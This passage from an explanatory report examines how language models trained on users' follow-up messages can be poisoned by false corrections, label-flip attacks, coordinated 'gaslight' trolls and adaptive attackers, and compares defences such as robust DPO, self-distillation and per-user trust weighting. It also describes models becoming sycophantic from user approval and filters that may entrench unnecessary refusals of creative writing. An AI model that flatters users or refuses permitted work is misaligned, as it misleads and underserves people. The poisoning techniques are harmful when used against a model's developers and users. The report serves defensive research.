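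When a filter removes unjustified complaints, the developer who writes its instructions decides which complaints are justified. Peng's instructions for the refusal check describe violence and sexual content as harmful, and creative writing as harmless. A request for a violent story fits both descriptions. If gpt-oss-120b classifies it as harmful, a novelist's complaint about being refused counts as evidence that the refusal was correct.

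This is a reason to publish the instructions and have people read a sample of the rejected complaints, ideally people with different views on what a model should refuse. With only 572 corrections, they could read every one. It isn't a reason to do without a standard, because leaving the complaints in would also mean taking a side, and the 28.5% figure shows the effect of leaving them in.

The filtering model can also discard correct feedback because it lacks the knowledge to verify it. This is less of a problem if the filter only has to recognize complaints. Someone who reads "you calculated the last step wrong" can tell that it's a complaint without doing the calculation. Judging whether the complaint is correct is harder, because the filter is likely to have the same blind spots as the judges that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested. A filter that keeps only the complaints it can confirm will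 therefore tend to lose the ones that would have been most useful for training.

Taking users at their word avoids that loss but lets false feedback through. Peng's instructions list "This code doesn't run" as an example of an error correction, but gpt-oss-120b doesn't run the code. Anyone can write that sentence about a program that works, and a filter that selects for relevance and clarity will keep it because it is relevant, specific and polite.

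Filtering can increase the share of false feedback. Suppose a log contains 1,000 complaints, 900 honest and 100 false. A filter that fails to detect half of the honest complaints, as GPT-4o did in Shi and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, keeps 450 of them. If saboteurs wrote the false ones clearly enough that the filter keeps all 100, the share of false complaints rises from 10% to about 18%.

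## Learning rules that discount unreliable feedback

A filter sometimes drops the wrong messages. A developer can instead keep all the data and change how the model learns from it. One way is to assume a certain share of the labels are wrong and correct the training loss accordingly. Another is self-distillation, which uses the text of a follow-up message to work out which parts of an answer to change.

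### Correcting for a known error rate

Suppose users prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but a random 20% of the recorded preferences are the wrong way round. The data will then show a preference for A in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons. In general, if p is the true share and e is the flip rate (the share of labels that are the wrong way round), the observed share q is

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

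A developer who knows that e is 0.2 can therefore recover the true figure: (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8.

Dividing by 0.6 makes the estimate less precise because it magnifies the random error in the 68%, multiplying the variance by 1/0.6², or about 2.8. A 68–32 split is also noisier than an 80–20 split, so the developer needs about 3.8 times as many comparisons as with clean labels for the same precision. At a flip rate of 0.4, the correction multiplies the variance by 25. At 0.5, the correction fails because the labels split 50–50 whatever users prefer.

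Robust DPO builds this correction into the DPO loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)}{1-2e},$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y^+,y^-)$ is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(y^-,y^+)$ is the loss for the opposite label. With e = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the first loss minus 0.33 times the second. Averaged over random flips, it equals the loss on clean labels. An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the two losses in proportions of 0.8 and 0.2. This keeps the model from becoming too sure of any one label but doesn't remove the bias.

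According to the guide, flip rates between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. Chat logs can be much noisier. In Liu and colleagues' test on LMSYS-Chat-1M, labeling the answer after a complaint as the better one would be wrong for 42% of pairs by the scorer's standard, and correcting for this would multiply the variance by about 39.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, which doesn't need a flip rate. It gives less weight to pairs whose recorded label is improbable under the current model, and a setting called β′ controls how much less. *CompassDPO* (2026) compared these methods on a set of safety preferences after reversing up to 30% of the labels at random. All of them got worse as the flip rate rose. Conservative and robust DPO declined noticeably but held up better than ordinary DPO, and Dr. DPO was the best of the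 existing methods. The paper's own method, which weakens updates that conflict with the model's current ranking, outperformed them all.

That test flipped labels at random, as robust DPO assumes, yet robust DPO still lost much of its accuracy. The two better methods rely partly on the model's existing predictions, which is risky with user feedback. When a user knows which software library the code needs and the model lacks that information, the model will assign the user's correction a low probability, and these methods may discount it as a mistake.

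### Why the errors in follow-ups aren't random

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO treat every comparison alike. But the errors in follow-up messages depend on the type of answer, the user and the topic. Users complain about justified refusals but rarely praise them, one person's taste affects all of their messages, and a campaign may target a single subject.

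In this invented example, the developer knows the average flip rate exactly but applies it to every topic:

| | Share of data | Actual flip rate | True preference for A | Observed | Corrected with e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most topics | 80% | 10% | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| Targeted topic | 20% | 60% | 80% | 44% | 40% |

The correction overshoots on most topics. On the targeted topic, it moves the estimate further from the truth, and the model learns to prefer the answer that most users like less. The same formula would work with the right rate for that topic: (0.44 − 0.6) / (1 − 1.2) = 0.8.

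*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) introduces a loss that estimates the flip rate for each comparison from its features, so a developer could, for instance, allow for more errors in complaints about refusals. But a true preference of 80% with many flips would explain the observed 44% as well as a true preference of 44% with none. To tell these apart, the developer needs either independently checked labels or an assumption about how errors arise.

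*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* weights each comparison separately. It flags labels that strongly contradict the pattern in the rest of the data and can reverse them. Its guarantees don't require the share of wrong labels to shrink as the data grow, but it can detect flipped labels only beyond a certain threshold, which depends on how much information a single annotation can provide. It would probably work poorly against a campaign of false labels on an obscure topic, where those labels may themselves set the pattern.

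A defence against deliberately flipped labels can choose which pairs to distrust without using the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) scores each pair by the damage a flip would do, which depends on how the two answers differ and not on which one the label favours. It then removes or down-weights the highest-scoring pairs. But honest labels on those pairs are also the most informative, so the paper divides the remaining error into the bias the defence would cause even with clean labels and the damage from flips it fails to remove.

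### Self-distillation from follow-up messages

All these methods need a label marking which of two answers is better. Kleine Buening and colleagues developed self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which needs only the request, the answer and the follow-up message. It relies on the fact that a model can often improve an answer when given the user's reaction.

The team puts the follow-up message into the prompt alongside the original request, with a note that it is a future user message and should guide the answer. With this prompt, the model becomes the hindsight policy, written $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o)$. It doesn't write a new answer. The team uses it to calculate how probable each token of the original answer would have been if the model had known what the user was going to say. The learning signal for token i is the log-ratio

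$$A_i = \log \frac{p_i^{\text{after}}}{p_i^{\text{before}}},$$

where $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the token's original probability, given the request and the part of the answer that precedes it, and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is its probability once the follow-up is in the prompt too. If the follow-up makes the token more probable, $A_i$ is positive and training reinforces the token. If the follow-up makes it less probable, training discourages it.

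Suppose a model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." In this made-up example, the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.7 and the comma after it 0.6, and the complaint changes these to 0.8 and 0.03. The log-ratios are about +0.13 for "YES" and −3.0 for the comma, so training keeps the "YES" and strongly discourages the comma. The words "water is wet" may get only small penalties, because once the comma is there, the sentence is likely to continue in much the same way even with the complaint. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the "YES" the user wanted.

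One can also describe the update as moving the model's ordinary predictions towards those of the hindsight policy, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big).$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the bar means the hindsight policy stays fixed during each update. The team proves that both versions lead to the same update on average. Both train the model to answer as if it had already read the follow-up, and neither needs a separate reward model, a rewritten answer or a stronger teacher.

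SDPO works best when the model trains on answers it has just written. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers in WildChat, so training on them only approximates this setup, and the researchers acknowledge that it introduces bias.

### Does it maximise the user's reward?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect SDPO to serve users. They make two assumptions:

$$p(o \mid x,y) \propto p(o \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}, \qquad \pi_\theta(y \mid x,o) \propto p(o \mid x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

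The first is the model of users described earlier, in which people favour the messages from which they stand to gain most. The second says that the hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule and treats the message as a clue to the answer that came before it. Averaged over the messages a user might send, the log-ratio for a whole answer is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,o)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y),$$

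where r(x, y) is the user's hidden reward. On this basis, the team interprets SDPO as implicitly maximising that reward. They offer the result only as intuition.

It is weak support for the method, because Z depends on the answer. In DPO, the matching term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, but here it doesn't. If an answer gives the user 10 extra units of reward whatever they write next, r(x, y) and log Z both rise by 10, and the log-ratio stays the same. Under these assumptions, the average log-ratio measures only how much an answer changes what users go on to write, so an answer that nearly always draws complaints can score as high as one that nearly always draws thanks.

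The second assumption also conflicts with the YES-or-NO example. Suppose "YES" and "YES, water is wet." are equally probable at first, and users complain after 2% of the short answers and 60% of the long ones. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the probability of the long answer to 97%, so a hindsight policy that followed the rule would reinforce the mistake. SDPO avoids this because its prompt presents the message as guidance for a new answer, not as evidence of which answer the user received. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

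### Results on real conversations

The comparison of filtered and random conversations described earlier used Qwen3-8B. The team also trained three other models on the filtered set. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B and two of the others:

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Instruction following (IFEval) | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
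| Qwen3-8B | None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| | Filtered | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| | Random | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
| | Filtered | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | None | 50.4 | 80.2 | 1.7 | 8.2 | 28.4 |
| | Filtered | 51.8 | 80.4 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. The exception is Qwen3-4B's eight-point gain on AlpacaEval, but the team chose the learning rate on that model, and its score on hard prompts fell. The gains don't come from imitating the logged answers, since fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9.

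It is less clear how much the users' messages contributed. The team reports no comparison with answers paired with follow-ups from unrelated conversations. If those pairs gave similar gains, the improvement would come from the training procedure rather than from what users said. Language models also judged the answers on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that such judges can miss corrections.

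*Different Feedback, Different Updates* retested a version of SDPO with simulated users on MemoryBench, a benchmark for learning from past feedback. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.17 to 49.56, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. Ministral3-14B's average score fell from 49.81 to 48.69.

The same paper proposes a method called SLIFT, which divides each follow-up message into separate points before training. A point is a "Fix" if every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, as with "I said YES or NO only." It is a "Spec" if only some good answers would satisfy it, as with the vegan pasta recipe. Anything vague, unrelated or in conflict with the request is "Null". SLIFT uses self-distillation to train the model's default behaviour on the Fix points alone. A second component learns from the Spec points when to add an optional refinement. The Null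 points are not used.

With SLIFT, the two models scored 55.85 and 53.22 on MemoryBench. Gains were smaller on real conversations, about 2.5 points on AlpacaEval for Ministral3-14B. When the researchers trained the default behaviour on both Fix and Spec points, the AlpacaEval score fell from 66.35 to 64.61. This supports the idea that a general model shouldn't learn every user's wishes, even when they are genuine.

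The paper also shows why results with simulated users may be too optimistic. A language model rated feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, specific, actionable and helpful in finding the problem. It gave this rating to the feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones.

### Unrelated messages and simulated users

SDPO has no separate step for removing messages that aren't feedback, and in principle it doesn't need one. If the user follows the draft email mentioned earlier with "What is 27*4?", the question has no bearing on how the email should be written. The hindsight policy assigns nearly the same probabilities as before, so the log-ratios are close to zero and the update does almost nothing. But a request to make the email more formal leads to strong penalties for words such as "Hey" and "Quick".

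Kleine Buening and colleagues demonstrate this with 24 example interactions but don't measure how often it works. They also found that unrelated messages sometimes had a weakly positive effect, mostly on words the model had been unsure about. A user who gives up on a bad answer and changes the subject may therefore slightly reinforce it. Each effect is small, but new requests are common in WildChat, so these effects may be one reason training on random conversations lowered the score on hard prompts.

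SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B played a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, and Qwen3-4B trained on its replies. The trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% of the time after 200. In another run, the team reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its style. In a longer experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user, and the team added three compatible preferences, such as a dislike of emojis, one after another. The model kept the earlier preferences while learning the later ones.

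These simulated users were unusually cooperative. They were instructed to comment only on how well the answer fitted their profile, and the judge was given the same profile and told to ignore factual correctness. The results show that a consistent user can change the model quickly, since 50 interactions, at 16 per update, amount to only about three updates. The results give no reason to think that a user who lied consistently would find this harder.

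### Relevance is not sincerity

SDPO discounts a message if it has little effect on what the model would write, but a lie can have a large effect. If a user falsely says "That function was removed in version 3," the hindsight policy may stop using the function, and training will then teach the model to avoid it. The calculation also contains nothing about the sender, so a sincere user and one trying to sabotage the model cause the same update if they send the same message about the same answer.

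The model's own knowledge offers some protection against unreliable feedback. A user who insists that 7 × 8 is 54 may hardly change its predictions, but the protection is weakest on obscure subjects and matters of judgement. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether someone was wrong not to tip when picking up food. Qwen3.6-27B answered no in 14 of 15 attempts, but yes in 4 of 5 when the user added that they thought the person was in the wrong. The researchers constructed such cases to study sycophancy, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. But if the user gave this opinion in a follow-up, SDPO would probably train the model to answer yes even to people who had expressed no opinion.

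Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest that developers could add principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback, but they don't test this.

The idea is plausible because the wording of the extra context affects what the model learns. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model with critiques from a second, fixed model. Critiques that followed the model's reasoning step by step improved accuracy by 5.27 points more than showing the model the correct solution. Kara and Ersoy did not test dishonest critiques.

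A principle such as "do not drop a safety warning because the user objects to it" could protect a model from a campaign against warnings. A principle such as "accept a correction only if it is true" would help only where the model can tell whether the correction is true. It might also lead the model to reject correct information that is new to it, which is often the most useful. A fair test would therefore include true and false corrections that sound equally convincing and measure how many of each the model accepts.

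Adding principles would also change the model in ways that have nothing to do with the user's message. If c stands for the principles, the new log-ratio has two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,o,c)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,o,c)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,c)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,c)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

The first part is the effect of the user's message on a model that already has the principles. The second is the effect of the principles alone, which would be present even if the user had asked about 27 × 4. A developer who doesn't want to train the principles into the model can use only the first part. It would also be safer to use a fixed copy of the model for the hindsight policy, as SLIFT does. Otherwise, users who change the model also change how it interprets the next complaint.

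### OpenClaw-RL: votes and hints

A developer can have a model interpret the user's message first instead of using the raw message. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can carry out tasks on a user's computer. The system keeps training while people use the assistant. After each answer, a separate scoring model reads what happened next, such as the user's reply or an error from a program, and extracts two kinds of signal from it.

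The first is a vote of +1, −1 or 0 on the answer. The system can collect several votes and use the majority. The second is a short hint on how to improve the answer, which the scoring model writes only if the reply contains a meaningful correction. "Thanks, looks good" produces a vote but no hint, while "you should have checked the file first" produces both. The system adds the hint to the original prompt, and the model learns from the resulting change in its token probabilities, much as in SDPO. The training loss is the sum of the vote loss and the hint loss.

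Two further rules keep a hint from changing the model too abruptly. The scoring model writes three candidate hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's most likely next words the least. In the personal-assistant experiments, the system also limits each token's log-ratio to between −1 and 1, so a hint counts as changing a token's probability by a factor of at most about 2.7.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users: a student who didn't want homework to look as if AI had written it, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted how many sessions the model needed before its first answer met the user's wishes three times in a row. These are the averages:

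| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stores memories, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stores memories, no training) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints clearly worked better than using either alone. It was faster than storing what the user had said when all three users shared a model, but almost no faster when they had separate models. For personalisation, a developer could therefore store the feedback as text, which is easier to inspect or delete than a change in the model's weights.

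The student's preference shows a different problem. The student sincerely wanted to disguise the use of AI, and the shared model learned this preference alongside the teacher's. The scoring model was meant to judge whether users were satisfied and what they wanted, not whether a developer should want a shared model to learn those preferences.

OpenClaw-RL's safeguards make training more stable, but they don't identify bad feedback. A clear, specific lie can produce a −1 vote and a good hint. The limit on log-ratios weakens each lie, but it also weakens true corrections, and an attacker can repeat the lie. Choosing the hint that disturbs the model least may favour a small, plausible falsehood over a correction that requires a very different answer. Wang and colleagues tested only cooperative users. They write that misleading or malicious feedback "may poison the model if used directly for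 online updates" and call for stronger filtering of the training data.

### Adding a trust or safety term

A learning rule could include an explicit measure of trust. One simple form would be

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{hindsight}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{safe}}),$$

where w is the trust placed in a message, from 0 to 1, and $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a model whose behaviour the developer wants to preserve. SLIFT already has a term like the second, with the original model as $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. If w and λ are both 1, the best compromise moves the model's log-probabilities halfway to the hindsight policy, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This halves the effect of honest and dishonest messages alike, so only w can treat them differently.

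Researchers have begun to use such weights in self-distillation, but mostly for tasks with checkable answers. *Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (2026) weights a model's attempts at reasoning problems by a judge's rating of their reliability and by the model's uncertainty. *UniSD* (2026) also uses reliability weights. It evaluates them on reasoning, coding and tool-use benchmarks, and leaves interactive settings with sparse or delayed feedback to future work. Neither method was designed to recognise dishonest users.

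Other methods use the outcome of a task to decide how to treat the guidance. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that reverses guidance if it favours failed attempts or counts against successful ones, and ignores it if the evidence is weak. This would suit a coding assistant that can run tests, but it wouldn't help with a complaint that an answer is too cautious, because there is no test to run.

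*Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) divides feedback into parts and removes them one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the update. If a complaint contains both an error report and the claim "my doctor said so", a developer could use this method to see which part is changing the answer and check it. The paper also warns that self-distillation on answers that are already correct can make training collapse. It therefore uses feedback only for incorrect answers, but it is rarely clear from a chat log which answers those are.

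To keep a model safe during training, a developer can choose which models it learns from. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that combines guidance from the original, safe model and a model trained for the task, to limit the damage from malicious fine-tuning. When training on user feedback, a developer could switch to the safe model's guidance whenever a user objects to a refusal. That would protect existing refusals, including unnecessary ones, but it wouldn't stop users from teaching the model false facts.

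Changing the learning rule seems to work better than filtering against sycophancy, at least when the developer knows what to look for. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained OLMo-3-7B with DPO on preference data that made it more sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples reduced sycophancy little more than lowering the learning rate would have, and the model also learned less from the data. Two other methods changed the training itself, using a pattern in the model's internal activity linked to sycophancy. With these, the model learned from the data without becoming more sycophantic. They could be useful for training on follow-ups, since approval of flattery is a known problem with a recognisable pattern, though lies about software versions or medical advice share no such pattern.

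If a lie and an honest correction use the same words, a learning rule that weights feedback by its text alone can't distinguish them. It also needs a check on the claim or information about who sent it. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore call for systems that record where feedback comes from and assign trust by source.

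## Weighting feedback by who gave it

A false correction can look just like a true one, but a user who sends one often sends more, so the rest of the user's record is useful evidence. Suppose a model predicts the correct label for each message, and that honest users contradict it 20% of the time and saboteurs 80% of the time (invented figures). If 5% of users are saboteurs, a single contradiction raises the probability that a user is a saboteur to 17%. Eight contradictions in ten messages raise it to more than 99%.

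### Helpers and six kinds of troll

Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They built SafetyMix, a benchmark in which simulated users each supply about ten short texts and label each one safe or unsafe. Crowdworkers wrote the texts, and the team added the false labels. A developer trains a classifier on 200 of these texts, and the benchmark measures its error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. In one setting, all the users are helpers, who label correctly. In each of the other six, half the users are trolls of a single kind.

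The team's main methods all start with cross-validation. The developer splits the training texts into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. After repeating this for every part, the developer has a prediction to compare with each user's label.

One option is to remove every message whose label contradicts the prediction. Another is to remove everything from any user whose labels contradict it too often. Combined removal drops the worst users completely and then drops the suspicious messages of everyone else. The last option gives each message x a soft score:

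$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(x).$$

Here f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, and g(x) is the average of f over the same user's other messages. The developer removes messages that score below a cut-off. With α at ½, a message rated 0.6 from a user who averages 0.2 scores 0.4. The same message from a user who averages 0.9 scores 0.75, so a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the first and keep the second. If α is 1, the user's record doesn't count. (The paper's text gives 0 for this case, which contradicts its formula.)

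These are the classifier's error rates, in per cent:

| Users | What the trolls do | Ordinary training | Remove messages | Remove users | Remove both | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | – | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard trolls | Reverse 80% of their labels | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Master trolls | The same, on texts that are hard to judge | 29 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
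| Lazy trolls | Label 80% of texts at random | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Safe trolls | Mark everything safe | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 17 | 6 |
| Unsafe trolls | Mark everything unsafe | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 21 | 5 |
| Gaslight trolls | Supply only subtle unsafe texts and mark them safe | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

Standard trolls raised the error rate from 4% to 31% under ordinary training, and combined removal brought it down to 12%. Removing whole users did worse than removing single messages because it also discarded the fifth of texts that a standard troll labels correctly, which matters when there are only 200 texts. With standard trolls, combined removal caught 83% of the bad examples, but 46% of what it removed was good data. That loss matters less to a developer with a million conversations than to one with 200 texts.

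### Why gaslight trolls defeated every method

With gaslight trolls, combined removal had a higher error rate than ordinary training (28% versus 21%). Cross-validation checks each label against a model trained on other users' labels. The helpers supply only ordinary texts, so every subtle unsafe text comes from a troll and is labeled "safe". The checking model learns that such texts are safe, so its predictions match the trolls' labels. They may then contradict helpers' correct "unsafe" labels.

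The detection figures fit this explanation. Removal by message caught only 12% of the trolls' examples, and 71% of what it removed was honest. Combined removal caught 63%, but about a third of what it removed was honest. If those honest messages were mostly ones helpers had marked unsafe, the classifier lost its best examples of unsafe text.

This can't fully explain the results, because removing whole users affected only trolls and eliminated 63% of their examples, but still gave the worst error rate, 38%. The paper doesn't explain this result. One possible cause is that the developer also decides when to stop training and where to set the threshold by checking against 24 texts that the same mix of users labelled.

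The gaslight case could easily occur in a chat log. If everyone who asks about an obscure drug is spreading a false claim about it, a checking model has no honest feedback on that drug to learn from.

### What BlenderBot 3's users did

Ju and colleagues also tried the soft score on messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the sampled user messages to be poor, for instance off topic or nonsensical, and 42% of the poor ones to be rude or inappropriate. For the detection test, three crowdworkers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and an existing safety classifier supplied f(x). Taking the user's other messages into account identified the poor ones more accurately than judging each message alone.

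However, the test only covered bad messages. These users hadn't labelled anything, so nobody could check whether the ones who wrote rude messages would also have given dishonest ratings.

The follow-up study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, suggests that many users who send abusive messages still give genuine feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Crowdworkers judged 54.5% of the users' messages in these conversations to be bad, compared with 24.6% in the others. The gap in the quality of feedback was much smaller. Of the replies that users marked as off topic, crowdworkers considered 36% good in adversarial conversations and 39% good in ordinary ones. Likes were somewhat less reliable in adversarial conversations, where crowdworkers agreed with 81% of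 them, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. A developer who ignored everyone who swears at the chatbot would therefore lose a lot of genuine feedback.

Xu's team then removed users whose thumbs ratings often contradicted a cross-validated model. Training a reward model on the remaining ratings raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%, a far smaller gain than in SafetyMix, where half the users were trolls. The real ratings were probably much cleaner to begin with. Training on 22,928 crowdworker labels gave 88.8%, but crowdworkers had also labelled the test examples, which favours a model trained on their judgements.

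Crowdworkers aren't a consistent standard for judging user feedback either. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), they agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of users' dislikes. In Xu's later, larger sample, they agreed with 90% of the likes but only about half of the dislikes.

### When trolls are the majority

Cross-validation measures how well a user agrees with everyone else, so if most users are trolls who lie in the same way, it will flag the honest ones as outliers. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) borrows a different approach from essay grading, where several people mark the same essay and a statistical model corrects for strict and lenient graders.

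The method, latent class analysis, ignores the content of the texts. It assumes that each text belongs to one of two hidden groups and that each user has a fixed probability of marking a text "safe" in each group. An algorithm starts with a guess at the groups, uses it to estimate each user's probabilities, uses those to improve the grouping, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

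Weighting feedback by who gave it can work when most users are trolls, because a person who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right. If a troll reverses 95% of their labels, each label changes the odds between the two groups by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. An honest user who mislabels 5% of the time changes them by the same factor in the other direction. But a troll who picks 95% of their labels at random is right 52.5% of the time, so each of those labels changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.1.

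Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 texts, with five randomly chosen users labelling each text. When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the true labels with high accuracy and always beat a majority vote. When 90% of the users instead labelled almost everything at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the method directly with the SafetyMix methods.

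The algorithm finds two groups of texts but doesn't identify which is safe, because the labels would look the same if the groups were swapped and every honest user were a troll. (Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about people who always act against their own wants relies on the same ambiguity.) Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe, since a decent chatbot should produce safe text more than half the time. This means trusting the chatbot instead of its users. For feedback on answer quality, a developer could assume that most answers are good, but that may be false on difficult subjects. Having experts check a few dozen of the shared answers would be a better way to identify the honest group.

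The bigger obstacle in chat is that people rarely rate the same thing. Each user writes their own request and gets their own answer, and asking four strangers to judge it would expose a private conversation. A provider could collect several opinions on common questions, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, but it can easily check those answers without users. The method also needs many labels from each person, about 20 in these simulations, and can't use anyone who always gives the same label. Since chat users complain far more than they praise, this could exclude many honest people.

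### Trust scores for language-model feedback

Researchers have recently begun to account for rater reliability when training language models, but mostly with paid annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses datasets in which several people compared each pair of answers. For each possible true preference (A, B or a tie), its method estimates how often each annotator chooses each option. An annotator's reliability is their average rate of correct choices. The method uses these estimates to infer the true preference for each pair, drops the inferred ties, and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree.

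With Llama-3-8B and DPO, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most other comparisons also improved, though a few got slightly worse. The weighting is mild, since under the paper's formula a pair on which reliable annotators are evenly split still gets at least half of full weight. Without the reliability estimates, almost all the gain disappeared.

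The gain may not come from knowing which annotators are reliable. One of the two datasets has no annotator identities, so the team treated all the first-listed labels as one person's, all the second-listed labels as another's, and so on. Scores still rose in most comparisons. The estimates also marked 29% to 32% of pairs as ties, compared with about 12% under a simple vote, so part of the benefit may come from dropping unclear pairs. To check this, the team removed the pairs that annotators had felt least confident about, and that helped less.

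In Huang's results for the dataset with real identities, the annotators with the lowest reliability scores were mainly those who had labelled very few pairs. Their scores were low because the method had too little data for a stable estimate.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues describe a method with a similar aim, TriTrust-PBRL. It learns a reward model and a trust value for each expert at the same time, but from comparisons of trajectories (sequences of actions) rather than chat. In their paper on strategyproof training, Kleine Buening and colleagues mention another, by Hao and Duan, which gradually identifies the most accurate labeler and adjusts each labeler's weight to encourage honest reports. Other methods pay labelers in ways that reward honesty, but it is hard to imagine paying people who use a chatbot for free.

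No published method from 2025 or 2026 appears to learn a trust score for each chat user and apply it to their follow-up messages. The little that companies have disclosed suggests that they filter lightly instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on the "Love" reactions users gave Meta's assistant. The team did no major filtering and kept adversarial examples, partly to avoid introducing unexpected biases. It relied on separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic banned a few annotators who gave very poor data in 2022 but didn't select people for agreeing with each other, hoping that variety would make up for less checking.

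### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

A developer can also limit the harm from bad feedback without working out who sent it. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2025) proves guarantees for training on a fixed dataset when an attacker has corrupted a small share of it. But many systems keep learning after release, so an attacker can watch how the model changes and choose the next false example based on that.

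Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate an upper limit on the average long-run damage from such an attacker, whatever strategy they use. They assume that each new data point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε and must stay within a plausible range. To see why both assumptions matter, suppose a system keeps a running average of users' reports, honest reports average 0, and the attacker always sends the highest permitted value, 10. If ε is 5%, the estimate will settle around 0.5. If the attacker could send 1,000, it would settle around 50.

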